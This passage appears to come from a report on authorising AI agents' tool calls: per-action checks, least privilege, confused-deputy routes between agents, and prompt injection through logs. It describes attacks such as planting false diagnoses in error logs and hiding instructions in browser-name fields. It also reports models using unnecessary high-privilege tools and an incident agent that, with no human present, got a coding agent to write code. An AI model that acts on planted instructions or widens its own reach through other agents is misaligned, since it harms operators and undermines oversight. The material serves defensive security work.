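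The agencies also doubt that an organisation can settle an agent's permissions in advance. In their configuration scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who compromises one of its components can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agencies therefore recommend that a central service verify an agent's identity and authorisation at every request, even when the agent's task is low-risk.

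## The case for authorising each action instead of the account

The agencies' advice to verify an agent's authorisation at every request leads to a third position. On this view, even a carefully chosen list of permissions is too coarse, because the same permission can allow both helpful and harmful actions. For example, permission to restart services lets an outage agent restart the failing checkout service at 2:20 a.m., but it also lets the agent restart the customer database at noon on the busiest shopping day of the year.

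Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in detail in *Beyond OAuth*. OAuth is the web standard that lets a program act in an online service on a user's behalf. Its permissions, called scopes, each cover a type of action. If a user tells an agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only check whether the agent may make transfers. It doesn't know what amount or recipient the user specified, or that the user wanted only one transfer. Narrower scopes don't solve this, because the bank would need one for every combination of amount and recipient. Some amounts also aren't known until the task is under way, such as a quarter of the balance in another account. A spending limit isn't enough either, because a $500 cap would still let the agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

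Authorising each action follows an old principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies the principle to the moment when an agent calls a tool. Only then is there a definite action to judge, with a target and arguments. This suggests an answer to NIST's question about least privilege for unpredictable agents. A company doesn't have to predict an agent's actions if it can check each one against its rules as it arrives.

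Common frameworks for building agents don't authorise each action by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several and found that they control which tools an agent has, but don't check each call unless the developer adds a check.

### One restart allowed, one refused

Suppose the online shop gives its outage agent a tool for restarting services. At 2:19 a.m. the agent finds that the checkout service has stopped responding, and it proposes a call to restart the service, one server at a time, for incident 4127.

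Before the call reaches the servers, it goes to a policy service, a program outside the model that holds the company's rules. It confirms that the request comes from the outage agent and that incident 4127 is open. It then checks that the rules allow restarts during an incident, that the checkout service is on the incident's list of affected services, and that the arguments specify one server at a time. Everything matches, so the policy service issues a credential that works for one restart of the checkout service and expires after two minutes.

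A gateway, a program between the agent and the servers, attaches the credential and sends the command. It removes any passwords from the output before the model reads it, and it records the request, the rule that allowed it and the result.

At 2:23 the agent notices database timeouts and proposes restarting the customer database. The agent, the incident and the action are the same as before, but the policy service denies the request because the database isn't on the list of affected services. The agent posts its suggestion in the incident channel, and the engineer decides. If the account had a standing permission to restart services, the agent would have restarted the database before the engineer could decide.

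That refusal may not have been right, because although restarting the database could have cut off every other part of the shop, the database could also have been the cause of the outage. The policy service only checks requests against its rules, which don't cover why the checkout is failing, so it would also allow a pointless restart of the checkout service if the agent had misdiagnosed the outage.

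A short-lived credential protects against theft because an attacker who finds it in a log after it expires can't use it. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits its credentials by both time and number of uses. Attack success fell by about 42 per cent on average. The system also filters the agent's input, has a second model judge risky calls and rolls back suspicious changes, so the average doesn't show how much the credentials contributed.

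Checking each call also doesn't remove permissions that nobody needs any more. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising individual calls from maintaining least privilege over a permission's lifetime. The policy service could correctly allow or deny every restart while the underlying account keeps its restart permission for months after the last incident. Anyone who bypassed the gateway could then use that permission.

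### Where a company can narrow access

The controls in the restart example mostly limit the call and its arguments, but a company can also narrow access before the agent proposes an action and after the tool has run.

| What the company limits | In the outage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | The restart tool appears only during an open incident | The agent restarts the wrong service |
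| Calls | The agent may restart services but not release new code | It restarts every server at once |
| Arguments | It may restart only the checkout service, one server at a time | It restarts the service for no good reason |
| Data returned | The gateway removes customer addresses from log lines | The filter misses an address in an unusual format |
| Delegation | A second agent that helps gets access to the checkout logs only | The outage agent asks a person with wider access |

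Research systems tend to concentrate on one or two of these. AgenTRIM restricts the tools an agent can see at each step, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with delegation from one agent to another. MiniScope works out which OAuth permissions include others and looks for the smallest set that will do the job.

"Smallest" can be ambiguous, though. Permission to restart one service and permission to read every log don't include each other, so neither is plainly the lesser privilege. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope makes such choices by assigning each permission a cost, and its paper doesn't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Somebody therefore has to decide how harmful each permission could be, which is the same judgement that makes blast radius hard to estimate.

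### Agents that reach for the stronger tool

A company would need fewer checks if agents reliably chose the weakest tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Three tools had modest privileges, and three had wider access or bypassed a safeguard. Any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each modest tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would succeed. The agent had five turns.

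The study counted how often a model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three modest ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B reached 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made the behaviour more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

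This matters for an incident-response agent because the agent works while systems are failing. Infrastructure tasks, such as repairing cloud services, also produced some of the highest rates in the study. However, the study used simulated tools, and real tools rarely come in six interchangeable versions.

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of unnecessary privilege. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much less likely to carry out such requests, but their rate of unnecessary privilege use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other. They got better results by rewarding models for finishing tasks with lower-privilege tools and penalising them for escalating early. This cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent with little loss on general tests. The training scenarios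 had the same design as the test scenarios, so the improvement could be smaller on real systems. A company that rents a model from its maker usually can't retrain it this way.

Yang and colleagues found that telling a model to follow least privilege helped, but less so once several tools had failed. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and found a larger effect by the same measure (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). The instruction cut the rate from 38.4 to 9.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B and from 18.0 to 3.9 per cent for Kimi K2.5. When they combined the instruction with labels showing each tool's type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10, the rates fell to 2.9 and 1.7 per cent.

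But the measure doesn't count cases where a model tries each modest tool once, gets three temporary errors and then uses a powerful tool, even though retrying any of the modest tools would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, Kimi K2.5's rate without the instruction rose from 18.0 to 87.3 per cent. Labels alone mostly delayed the escalation. For each of the five larger models, the table gives the percentage of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point, and the percentage it completed without one.

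| Model | Used a powerful tool: plain prompt | With instruction | With instruction and labels | Completed without one: plain prompt | With instruction | With instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
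| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished few tasks. In most scenarios it tried each less powerful tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An on-call engineer might well prefer an agent that does this to one that works around the failure, even though the benchmark counts the task as unfinished.

Given these results, a company should add an instruction and labels, which takes little effort. But they still leave too many escalations to be the only control, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend them as a complement to enforcement outside the model. The experiments alone don't justify authorising each action, because the powerful tools were unnecessary in every scenario. A company could have solved the problem by removing those tools from the account, as Clinton recommends. Per-action authorisation is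 useful when the agent sometimes needs the powerful tool.

### Hiding a tool until the agent needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) addresses that situation by controlling which tools the model can see. In the paper's example, an agent asked to summarise an email shouldn't see the tools that send, forward or delete email.

For each tool, their software records what must be true before the tool can run, what its result establishes, how risky it is, and which facts authorise its use. At each step it looks for the route from the present situation to the goal with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus a penalty, λ, times the total risk of the tools used. A low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk tool as 1 and a high-risk tool as 4. The software shows the model only the next tool on the best route, and withholds that tool too if it is risky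 and its authorising fact is missing. It then offers a safer tool that can establish the fact, such as one that confirms the recipient of an email.

Iyer and Babu tested their software in an environment with 100 simulated tools, using a test program that obeyed every injected instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when the program was shown all the tools, and none succeeded with the software in place. They then used seven commercially hosted models to compare the software with a simpler filter that considers whether a tool is needed but not how risky it is. With the simpler filter, every model made the attacker's call in 25 per cent of trials. With the new software, no model made the call and all still completed every task that needed a risky tool, though they used about 17 per cent more text on average.

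The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a model can't call a tool that the software withholds. The experiment shows that the software withheld the right tools in an environment the researchers designed themselves. Withholding tools doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool that the software makes available, for example by sending an authorised email with the wrong contents.

The setting of λ also affected whether tasks succeeded. Suppose one route takes a single high-risk step and another takes four low-risk steps. If λ is 0.5, the risky route has a penalty of 3 and the safer one 4, so the software picks the risky route and gets stuck because it lacks authorisation. If λ is 2, the risky route's penalty rises to 9, and the software takes the safer one. In the experiment, half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed at 0.5, and none failed at 2. The low setting let no attack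 through, so a company watching only for attacks would have thought the system was working well.

The guarantee depends on who can establish the authorising facts. Iyer and Babu report that the defence fails when injected text can forge them. In the outage, the authorising fact is that an incident is open and lists the checkout service. If the agent can open incidents itself, a malicious log line could lead it to open one and then restart any service it had listed. The company would have to let only the monitoring program or an engineer open incidents, even though this is one of the chores it would most like to hand over.

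### Checking the arguments of every call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the best-known system of this type, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If the agent finds out that the user's Slack name is alice, for instance, a new rule might allow messages only to alice.

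An injected instruction can also mislead a model that writes rules, so Progent compares the new rules with the old using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. New rules that allow nothing extra take effect at once, but somebody must approve any that allow more. Only 6 per cent of the changes in one set of tests needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, every proposed change to the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules in the AgentDojo tests, no attack succeeded. Most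 of the attacks that still succeeded on the second benchmark involved an attacker's tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

Most of these tests ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and newer models resist many of the same attacks unaided. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which none of 20 attacks succeeded against two current models, even without a defence, so an enforcement system had nothing to improve. But a fixed set of attacks is an easy test, and Anthropic's figures show that attackers succeed considerably more often when they can adapt over many attempts.

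Sharma and colleagues go further than Progent and have the receiving service work out what the call should be. If the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase's system translates the request into a formula, and Citi signs the balance so that the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anybody else. On a benchmark they built from AgentDojo, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

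Those results depend on the user's request being unambiguous and on each service being able to run a language model to interpret it. Microsoft, where one of the researchers works, encourages websites to do this through its NLWeb initiative. The method suits payments better than incident response. "Pay a quarter of the balance" implies one correct call, whereas "find out why the checkout is failing" doesn't specify which log searches the agent should make. No user types a request to the outage agent at 2:10 a.m., either, so the company would need to derive the rules from the alert or write them in advance.

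*NOMOS* (2026) takes the second course and turns an organisation's written policies into rules for tool calls. Without the rules, attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded in 46.5 per cent of cases against one model and 44.1 per cent against another. The benchmark recorded no successful attacks once the rules were in force. But attackers still diverted payments to payees the account holder already knew, which the benchmark didn't count as successes. One of the models also carried out deletions ordered by an attacker in nine of the office tests. In a travel test, the same model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, because the written policy didn't forbid it.

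A check on each action enforces only the policy the company wrote, so it misses anything the policy leaves out. In the shop, an attacker who couldn't get the agent to restart the database might still get it to restart the checkout service repeatedly, because the policy permits each restart. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems. A cap on restarts per hour would help in this case, but only if someone had thought to add it to the policy.

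### What the checks cost

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists the need to define comprehensive policies as the main drawback of this approach, along with policy errors that open security holes or break legitimate functions. The shop would have to maintain a list of its services, the actions that suit each one and when an agent may take them. Software companies constantly rename and replace services. If a team splits the checkout service in two and nobody updates the rules, the agent will be locked out of half of it during the next outage.

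The experiments differ widely in how often enforcement refuses an action it should allow. Sharma and colleagues report no wrong refusals in 100 tasks. In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of approved payees blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Because there were so few tasks, that one refusal cut completion from 100 to 80 per cent. The attacks had all failed even without enforcement, so the system made the agent less useful on those tasks without making it measurably safer. Almost all these figures come from people testing systems they built themselves, and none comes from a production outage.

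Delay is probably a smaller problem if a program makes the decision. If each check takes a twentieth of a second, forty tool calls add two seconds to the investigation. A check that has to wake someone takes minutes. Lin and colleagues run the quick credential check before a second model judges the call, so the system doesn't spend time and money assessing a call it would refuse anyway.

The policy service also becomes critical to the company. If it depends on the same network or login system as the shop, an outage that the agent is needed to fix may also take down the service that authorises it. The company must then either leave the agent unable to act or use an emergency setting that lets calls through unchecked, which brings back the standing permission. An attacker who takes over the policy service can approve any action for every agent that relies on it, so its administrators need closer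 supervision than any single agent.

### When a plain service account is enough

Anthropic's incident-response agent would gain little from most of this, because it can't edit, delete or restart anything. A policy service would approve nearly every message and document, while adding rules to maintain and another system that could fail during an incident. Fixed limits on where the agent may post and create documents would provide most of the benefit, without the need to assess the circumstances of each call.

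Even for that agent, the case for checking what it reads is stronger. Its account can read across all its tools at any time, but it needs only the logs related to an open incident. A credential that covered only the affected services and expired when the incident closed would reduce what a hijacked agent could collect. The agent would also miss some diagnoses, because the cause of an outage often lies in a service that nobody has listed as affected yet.

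Per-action checks would probably not have prevented the agent's unplanned request for a code fix, because the agent was allowed to post in Slack. To prevent the request, a rule on tools and arguments would have had to limit whom the agent could address, and Anthropic would have had to foresee the need for that limit.

Authorising each action becomes more useful when a company adds a tool like the restart command. The agent needs the command perhaps twice a month, so the company can't remove it, but restarting the wrong service could take down the whole shop. Limiting the account to restarts of the checkout service would prevent that, but the agent could still restart checkout when there was no incident. A permission list can't prevent this, but a check on both the incident and the target can, and only this one tool needs it.

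## Does the permission list show everything the agent can change?

Anthropic's incident-response agent had a short permission list that let it read logs, post in Slack and write new documents. In November 2025, Clinton reports, Anthropic upgraded the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. Immediately afterwards, the agent caused a change to production code.

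During an incident, the incident agent had found the root cause in a stack trace, the list of function calls a program prints when it fails, before the person who would handle the incident arrived. It couldn't change code, but an internal coding agent similar to Claude Tag could, and both used Slack. The incident agent messaged the coding agent to ask for a fix. The coding agent wrote one and uploaded it as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. A person reviewed the change before it went into production.

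Anthropic's staff learned how this happened by afterwards reading the logs, which recorded the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The agent had reasoned that its assigned work was finished, that no human was there, and that it could try to fix the problem. Clinton attributes the new behaviour entirely to the model's greater intelligence. That is plausible, since nothing else about the agent had changed, but it was one incident, and he doesn't say how often the older model had found a cause before anyone arrived.

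The upgrade probably didn't create the route from the incident agent to the code. If the coding agent already took requests from other agents in Slack, the route existed under Opus 4 and the older model hadn't used it. Nobody would have found it by watching the agent for months or by rereading the permission list, which was accurate throughout.

### How a message becomes a stronger write

In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do directly. Its authority also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, Bob still has authority to read it as long as Alice sends him copies. In a mailing-list post, Karp (2026) says that someone with permission to use a service that updates a database on request has the authority to update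 the database.

An agent's declared write surface lists its permissions, while its effective write surface covers its authority, meaning everything it can cause to change. Miller and Shapiro point out that Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege could refer to either permissions or authority, and that the two readings differ enormously. Anthropic's agent had very few permissions but considerably more authority.

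The changes a Slack message can cause depend on who reads it. In a channel that only people read, the message adds text. If a coding agent reads the channel and responds, the same message can also lead to new code, and if another agent there can restart services, it can trigger a restart. The sender's permission list has the same entry in each case, "may post messages".

Security engineers call a version of this problem the confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to use its authority for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company gave its compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory. The directory also held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file as the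 destination. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so it overwrote the records. Hardy explains that the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but no way to specify which one a given write should use.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the problem by four conditions. The requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The definition doesn't require deception or bad intent. The November episode meets all four conditions, with the incident agent as the requester and the coding agent as the deputy.

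The coding agent's job was to write changes for colleagues who asked, so it worked as intended if Anthropic meant other agents to count as colleagues. But Clinton presents the request as a surprise, which suggests that nobody had decided whether they should count. He doesn't say whether the coding agent checked who was asking.

An agent may act on another agent's request without checking whether that agent is allowed to take the action itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an application in which an untrusted search agent that couldn't operate a smart lock sent messages to the other agents, and the agent in charge of the lock acted on them. The researchers also found that text retrieved from outside could lead a search agent that wasn't malicious to make the same request. This was a staged attack, so it shows that an agent can be used this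 way but not how often one would comply.

Hardy's remedy is to make the requester supply the authority along with the request. The compiler would then have written the debugging output using only the user's access, and the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed. The same rule would have stopped the incident agent, but it would also have prevented a useful fix, because the incident agent had no code access to pass on. A company that wants its agents to help each other in this way must let the more powerful agent use its own authority, and must decide which requesters may benefit from it.

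### Drawing the routes

A company can look for such routes by drawing a map:

1. Draw a node for every agent, every channel or shared document, every group of people, and every system that someone could change.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one node can cause another to act or change. The incident agent has an arrow to its Slack channel, and the channel has an arrow to each agent that responds to messages there.
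3. Follow the arrows from the agent under review and write down every change they lead to.
4. Mark each step that can't happen until a person approves it. Someone who merely could have seen the message doesn't count.

It helps to label each connection in an access diagram with the kind of permission it represents. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separately records who can send messages to whom, who can authorise an action, and who can ask a tool to carry it out. In its example, an agent that can neither approve nor pay a reimbursement can still pass on a claim that somebody approved it. If the paying agent accepts that claim without proof, the first agent can cause a payment using only its permission to send messages.

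Surapani and colleagues also distinguish the delegation of authority from the flow of information. As far as Clinton reports, nobody had delegated authority over code to Anthropic's incident agent, so a map of delegations would not have shown its route to the code through Slack, where the two agents could exchange information.

The table applies the method to the incident agent. Clinton's account establishes the two routes through the coding agent. The other routes are possibilities that follow from the agent's permissions.

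| Declared write | Change it can lead to | Where a person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Slack message | An engineer changes a system because of a wrong diagnosis | The engineer decides |
| Slack message | The coding agent uploads a code change | Nobody before the upload |
| Slack message | The uploaded change goes into production | A reviewer, before release |
| Slack message | Another agent that reads the channel uses its own tools | Depends on that agent |
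| New document | A person or agent acts on a mistake in the postmortem | Depends on the reader |

The agent's permission list would fill in only the first column of the table. Most of the work of completing it is finding out who reads each channel and what those readers can do.

Miller and Shapiro note that an analysis based only on who can reach what gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If the map shows no path from the agent to the payroll system, the agent can't change payroll by any of the mapped routes. If there is a path, the agent might still fail, for example because the coding agent refuses the request. A complete map therefore overstates what the agent will do. Omitting a path is more dangerous because the map then understates what the agent can do, and the missing arrow looks the same as a reliable "no".

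The name of a setting is a poor guide to what an agent can do. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined 13 configurations of three programming agents. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, and worked out the smallest group of people and agents that could cause each one. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's ordinary file editor, but the same 537 outcomes were possible as in the normal Build mode, because the agent kept its command line and could hand work to other agents. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

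Chen and colleagues also found that an extra agent doesn't necessarily act as a check. A second agent makes a harmful action harder if it has to agree first, but if it can take the same action alone, it only adds another way for the harm to happen. In one of OpenAI's Codex settings, each helper agent had the same authority as the main agent that started it.

The study covers programming tools with very broad access, so its numbers don't carry over to a service account with three narrow tools. It also gives every outcome equal weight and counts even a careless reviewer as a full participant. Its counts of what the agents could do are minimums, since the researchers may have missed some routes. A company's own map may miss routes too.

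The method also assumes that the company can see everything the agent's actions could affect. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. In a shared system, no single organisation can impose controls on all the agents. If the incident agent posted in a channel shared with a supplier, the supplier's agents might act on the message, and the company would have to ask the supplier what those agents could do.

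### Was a leaked log line the worst possible outcome?

Clinton acknowledges that the episode expanded the agent's blast radius, but he says the worst possible outcome was the coding agent uploading a change that contained a line from the production logs. Judging by the map, several worse outcomes seem possible, and he has to rule out each one.

His estimate depends on the reviewer rejecting a harmful fix. The most likely harmful fix is an honest mistake based on a wrong diagnosis, such as adding servers in the lost-cache outages that Palcuie described. That change might look sensible to a reviewer who hadn't traced the cause, and reviewers have reason to hurry during an outage. Reviewers at Anthropic also see a lot of agent-written code, because by July 2026 its internal coding agent was writing more than half of all the code that staff and agents submitted for review. If a reviewer approves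 a bad fix, faulty code reaches production and could prolong the outage or start another.

The estimate also treats an uploaded change as harmless until someone approves it. At many companies, an upload starts automatic tests that run the new code before anyone has read it. Clinton says the coding agent works on temporary machines kept apart from Anthropic's production keys and accounts. That would limit the damage if the tests run there too, but he doesn't say whether they do.

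If a log line was the worst outcome, then no other agent with useful permissions can have acted on the incident agent's messages. Anthropic found this hard to be sure of after its phishing exercise in February 2026. Staff discussed the successful prompt in Slack until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Evidently they couldn't tell in advance which agents, if any, would react.

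Even the log line becomes a somewhat bigger problem. In Clinton's original estimate, it appeared in a locked incident channel. In a pull request, everyone with access to the code can read it, and deleting it later may not remove it, because repositories normally keep old versions.

The Slack channel provided a record of the exchange, and Clinton is reassured that people could follow it there. But the agent asked for a fix precisely because nobody had arrived, and staff reconstructed its reasoning from the logs afterwards. Of the controls he describes, only the review could have stopped a bad fix from reaching production. His claim is therefore reasonable for the route the agent took only if the reviewer was careful, and it is too strong as a claim about the worst that could happen.

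Anthropic kept the route, and agents now regularly ask each other for help during its incidents. A company that also wanted to keep it could have the coding agent accept requests only from listed people and agents. This would be easier to maintain than restricting whom every other agent can message. If thirty agents can post in Slack and two of them can change code, the company needs two lists of permitted requesters instead of thirty lists of permitted recipients. It also wouldn't have to predict which of the thirty agents might make a request.

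### Access inside an approved destination or a default account

Like other agents, an approved destination can give an agent access that the permission list doesn't show. In the Claude Cowork flaw, the stolen files left through Anthropic's own service, which was an approved destination. Cowork needed the service to run the model, but the same address also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed destinations as a filter on where data could go. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a destination gives the agent every function available there.

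Clinton's guide, published two months later, is less careful on this point. It says an attacker has nowhere to send stolen data when an agent can reach only domains the company has chosen. The Cowork flaw is a counterexample, and many common services could also receive stolen data through an approved domain. An approved file-sharing site, for example, hosts the attacker's folders as well as the company's. On the map, such a destination needs a separate node for each function and, where possible, for each account.

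A platform can also give an agent permissions that its owner never chose. *Double Agents*, research by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks (reported in The Hacker News, 2026), examined agents on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running them. By default, a deployed agent came with a Google-managed service account. The researchers deployed an agent designed to reveal that account's credentials, then used them to read all the data in the project's cloud storage. A customer who listed only the tools written for the agent would have missed this access.

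The researchers built the malicious agent themselves, so a real attacker would first need to get one deployed or take over an existing one. The storage permissions they highlighted allowed reading data, not changing or deleting it. Google responded by documenting the accounts more fully and recommending that customers supply their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. XM Cyber, which reported separate weaknesses in Vertex AI's default accounts, says Google told it that the services were "working as intended". A company mapping what an agent can change should therefore start from the permissions the account actually holds, including any the platform added, not from the agent's design document.

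### Adding up permissions across agents

With a few agents, one person can draw the map by hand. For larger systems, Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, turns it into a calculation. He arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top (depth 0), then its divisions, departments, teams and individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on the depth, D, of the smallest unit that contains both resources:

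distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. An agent's radius is the greatest distance between any two actions it can take, and actions in different divisions are much farther apart than actions within one department.

Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or the two can communicate directly. He keeps only the arrows where the distance between the agents' actions reaches a threshold the company sets. Finally, he recalculates each agent's radius as if it also held the permissions of every agent it can reach.

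In his example, one agent writes to a record of wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations. Both are in the finance department, at depth 2, and F is 1.75, so the agent's radius is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads that queue and the engineering department's list of the contents of a software release. The smallest unit containing both departments is the operations division, at depth 1. Including the second agent's permissions raises the first agent's radius to 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219, four times the original figure.

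That is still below Parisel's limit of 0.5 for a single agent, but the model flags the pair because the first agent's authorisations can open the release list to the second. A reviewer who checked only whether each agent was under the limit would have approved both.

Parisel tested the method only on this example, which contains ten invented agents. He also set the threshold at exactly the distance between finance and engineering, so the links the model found between them are unsurprising. All the arrows came from shared resources rather than direct messages, so the example doesn't cover the kind of route that Anthropic's agent took in November.

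The radius measures how far an agent's access extends across the organisation, not how much harm the agent could do. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The model also leaves out availability, the main concern in an outage, and can't represent approvals that depend on circumstances. For Anthropic's incident agent, the model would add all the coding agent's permissions without accounting for the reviewer.

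For a large company with 200 agents and 50 actions each, the calculation takes about 100 million comparisons, which is little work for a computer. Keeping an accurate list of resources, permissions and communication links would be much harder, and Parisel leaves that problem outside his paper. For now, the calculation could help a security team choose which pairs of agents to examine by hand, but a low radius wouldn't be good evidence that an agent is safe.

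## Are an organisation's own logs and chat messages safe for an agent to read?

If engineers and other agents act on what the incident-response agent posts, it matters who can influence those posts. Clinton counts any text that an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted, so whether logs are safe for an agent to read depends on where their text comes from, whoever owns them. However, Clinton's team listed the agent's untrusted content as "none", because Anthropic's logs and Slack were both "inside the trust boundary".

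### Who writes an entry and who supplies its words

When a visitor to the online shop requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server writes an entry in its error log. The visitor can't edit that entry, but it usually quotes the web address requested, the page the visitor supposedly came from and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software supplies all three and can put almost any text in them, so even an accurate log can contain text chosen by an outsider.

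Error messages are an especially easy route because engineers want them to show the input that caused a failure. A failed login may leave the attempted username in the log, and a rejected form may leave what the customer typed. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that an attacker can therefore put text in the log without special access, by submitting an input that makes the application fail. Other fields are much safer. The program generates the time and error code itself, and a visitor can influence the recorded network address but can't fit a sentence into it.

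Clinton says that the agent's logs contain no personal information, but this doesn't show that they are safe to read, since a made-up browser name isn't personal information. He doesn't say which fields the logs include, so outsiders can't tell whether "none" was wrong for Anthropic's agent. However, the agent once found a root cause in a stack trace, and stack traces often come with an error message that quotes the failed input.

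Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's tool for summarising cloud logs. An outsider could hide instructions in the browser name sent with a web request, and the tool would process them when a customer asked about the logs. The customer wouldn't see the hidden text without opening the full log entry. Google had fixed the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it in September.

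In a May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic's engineers warned that tool output is "an attack surface even when the tool is trusted". Two months later, the answer in Clinton's guide was still "none".

### False diagnoses planted in the logs

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues published the first detailed study of this kind of attack in August 2025, after Anthropic had built its agent. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, they attacked agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Their software explored an application's public pages and sent faulty requests so that the application would copy the attacker's text into its records. On a simulated social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing that text.

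The requests could also start the agent. In the main tests, an alert went off after more than 100 web errors in a minute, and the attack caused more than that. An attacker may therefore be able to choose when the outage agent starts, as well as some of what it reads.

The planted text offered a plausible explanation for the errors and a fix that would weaken the system, such as reverting a program to an older version with a known security flaw. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on three simulated applications with two agent designs, two models and three harmful fixes, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent adopted the attacker's fix in 90 per cent of the 180 trials. The rate was lower, at 82 per cent, on a hotel booking site where the attacker's text could appear only inside web addresses and came out garbled.

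Ordinary prompt injections, which tell the model to drop its task, never worked in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the attack in more than half of those trials. The false diagnosis worked because it didn't require the agent to abandon its task. The agent was looking for a cause and a remedy, and the log appeared to contain both. Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details that an outsider might not know, such as the exact version of the server software.

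The study used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old, and GPT-4.1 was harder to fool. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models with 32 attacks planted in cloud logs and similar records, running each attack five times. When the models had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2 per cent of trials, the highest rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 ran it in 8.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When Shah told the models to report their findings without carrying out fixes, Llama's rate fell to 30 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 1.9 per cent, and the other models' rates were below 1 per cent.

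This is encouraging for an agent that only investigates, but Shah counted only the commands that models ran. A model that ran nothing but recommended the attacker's fix in its report would have counted as resisting. Pasquini's measure is more relevant to an agent whose main product is advice, because it counts a harmful recommendation as a success for the attacker.

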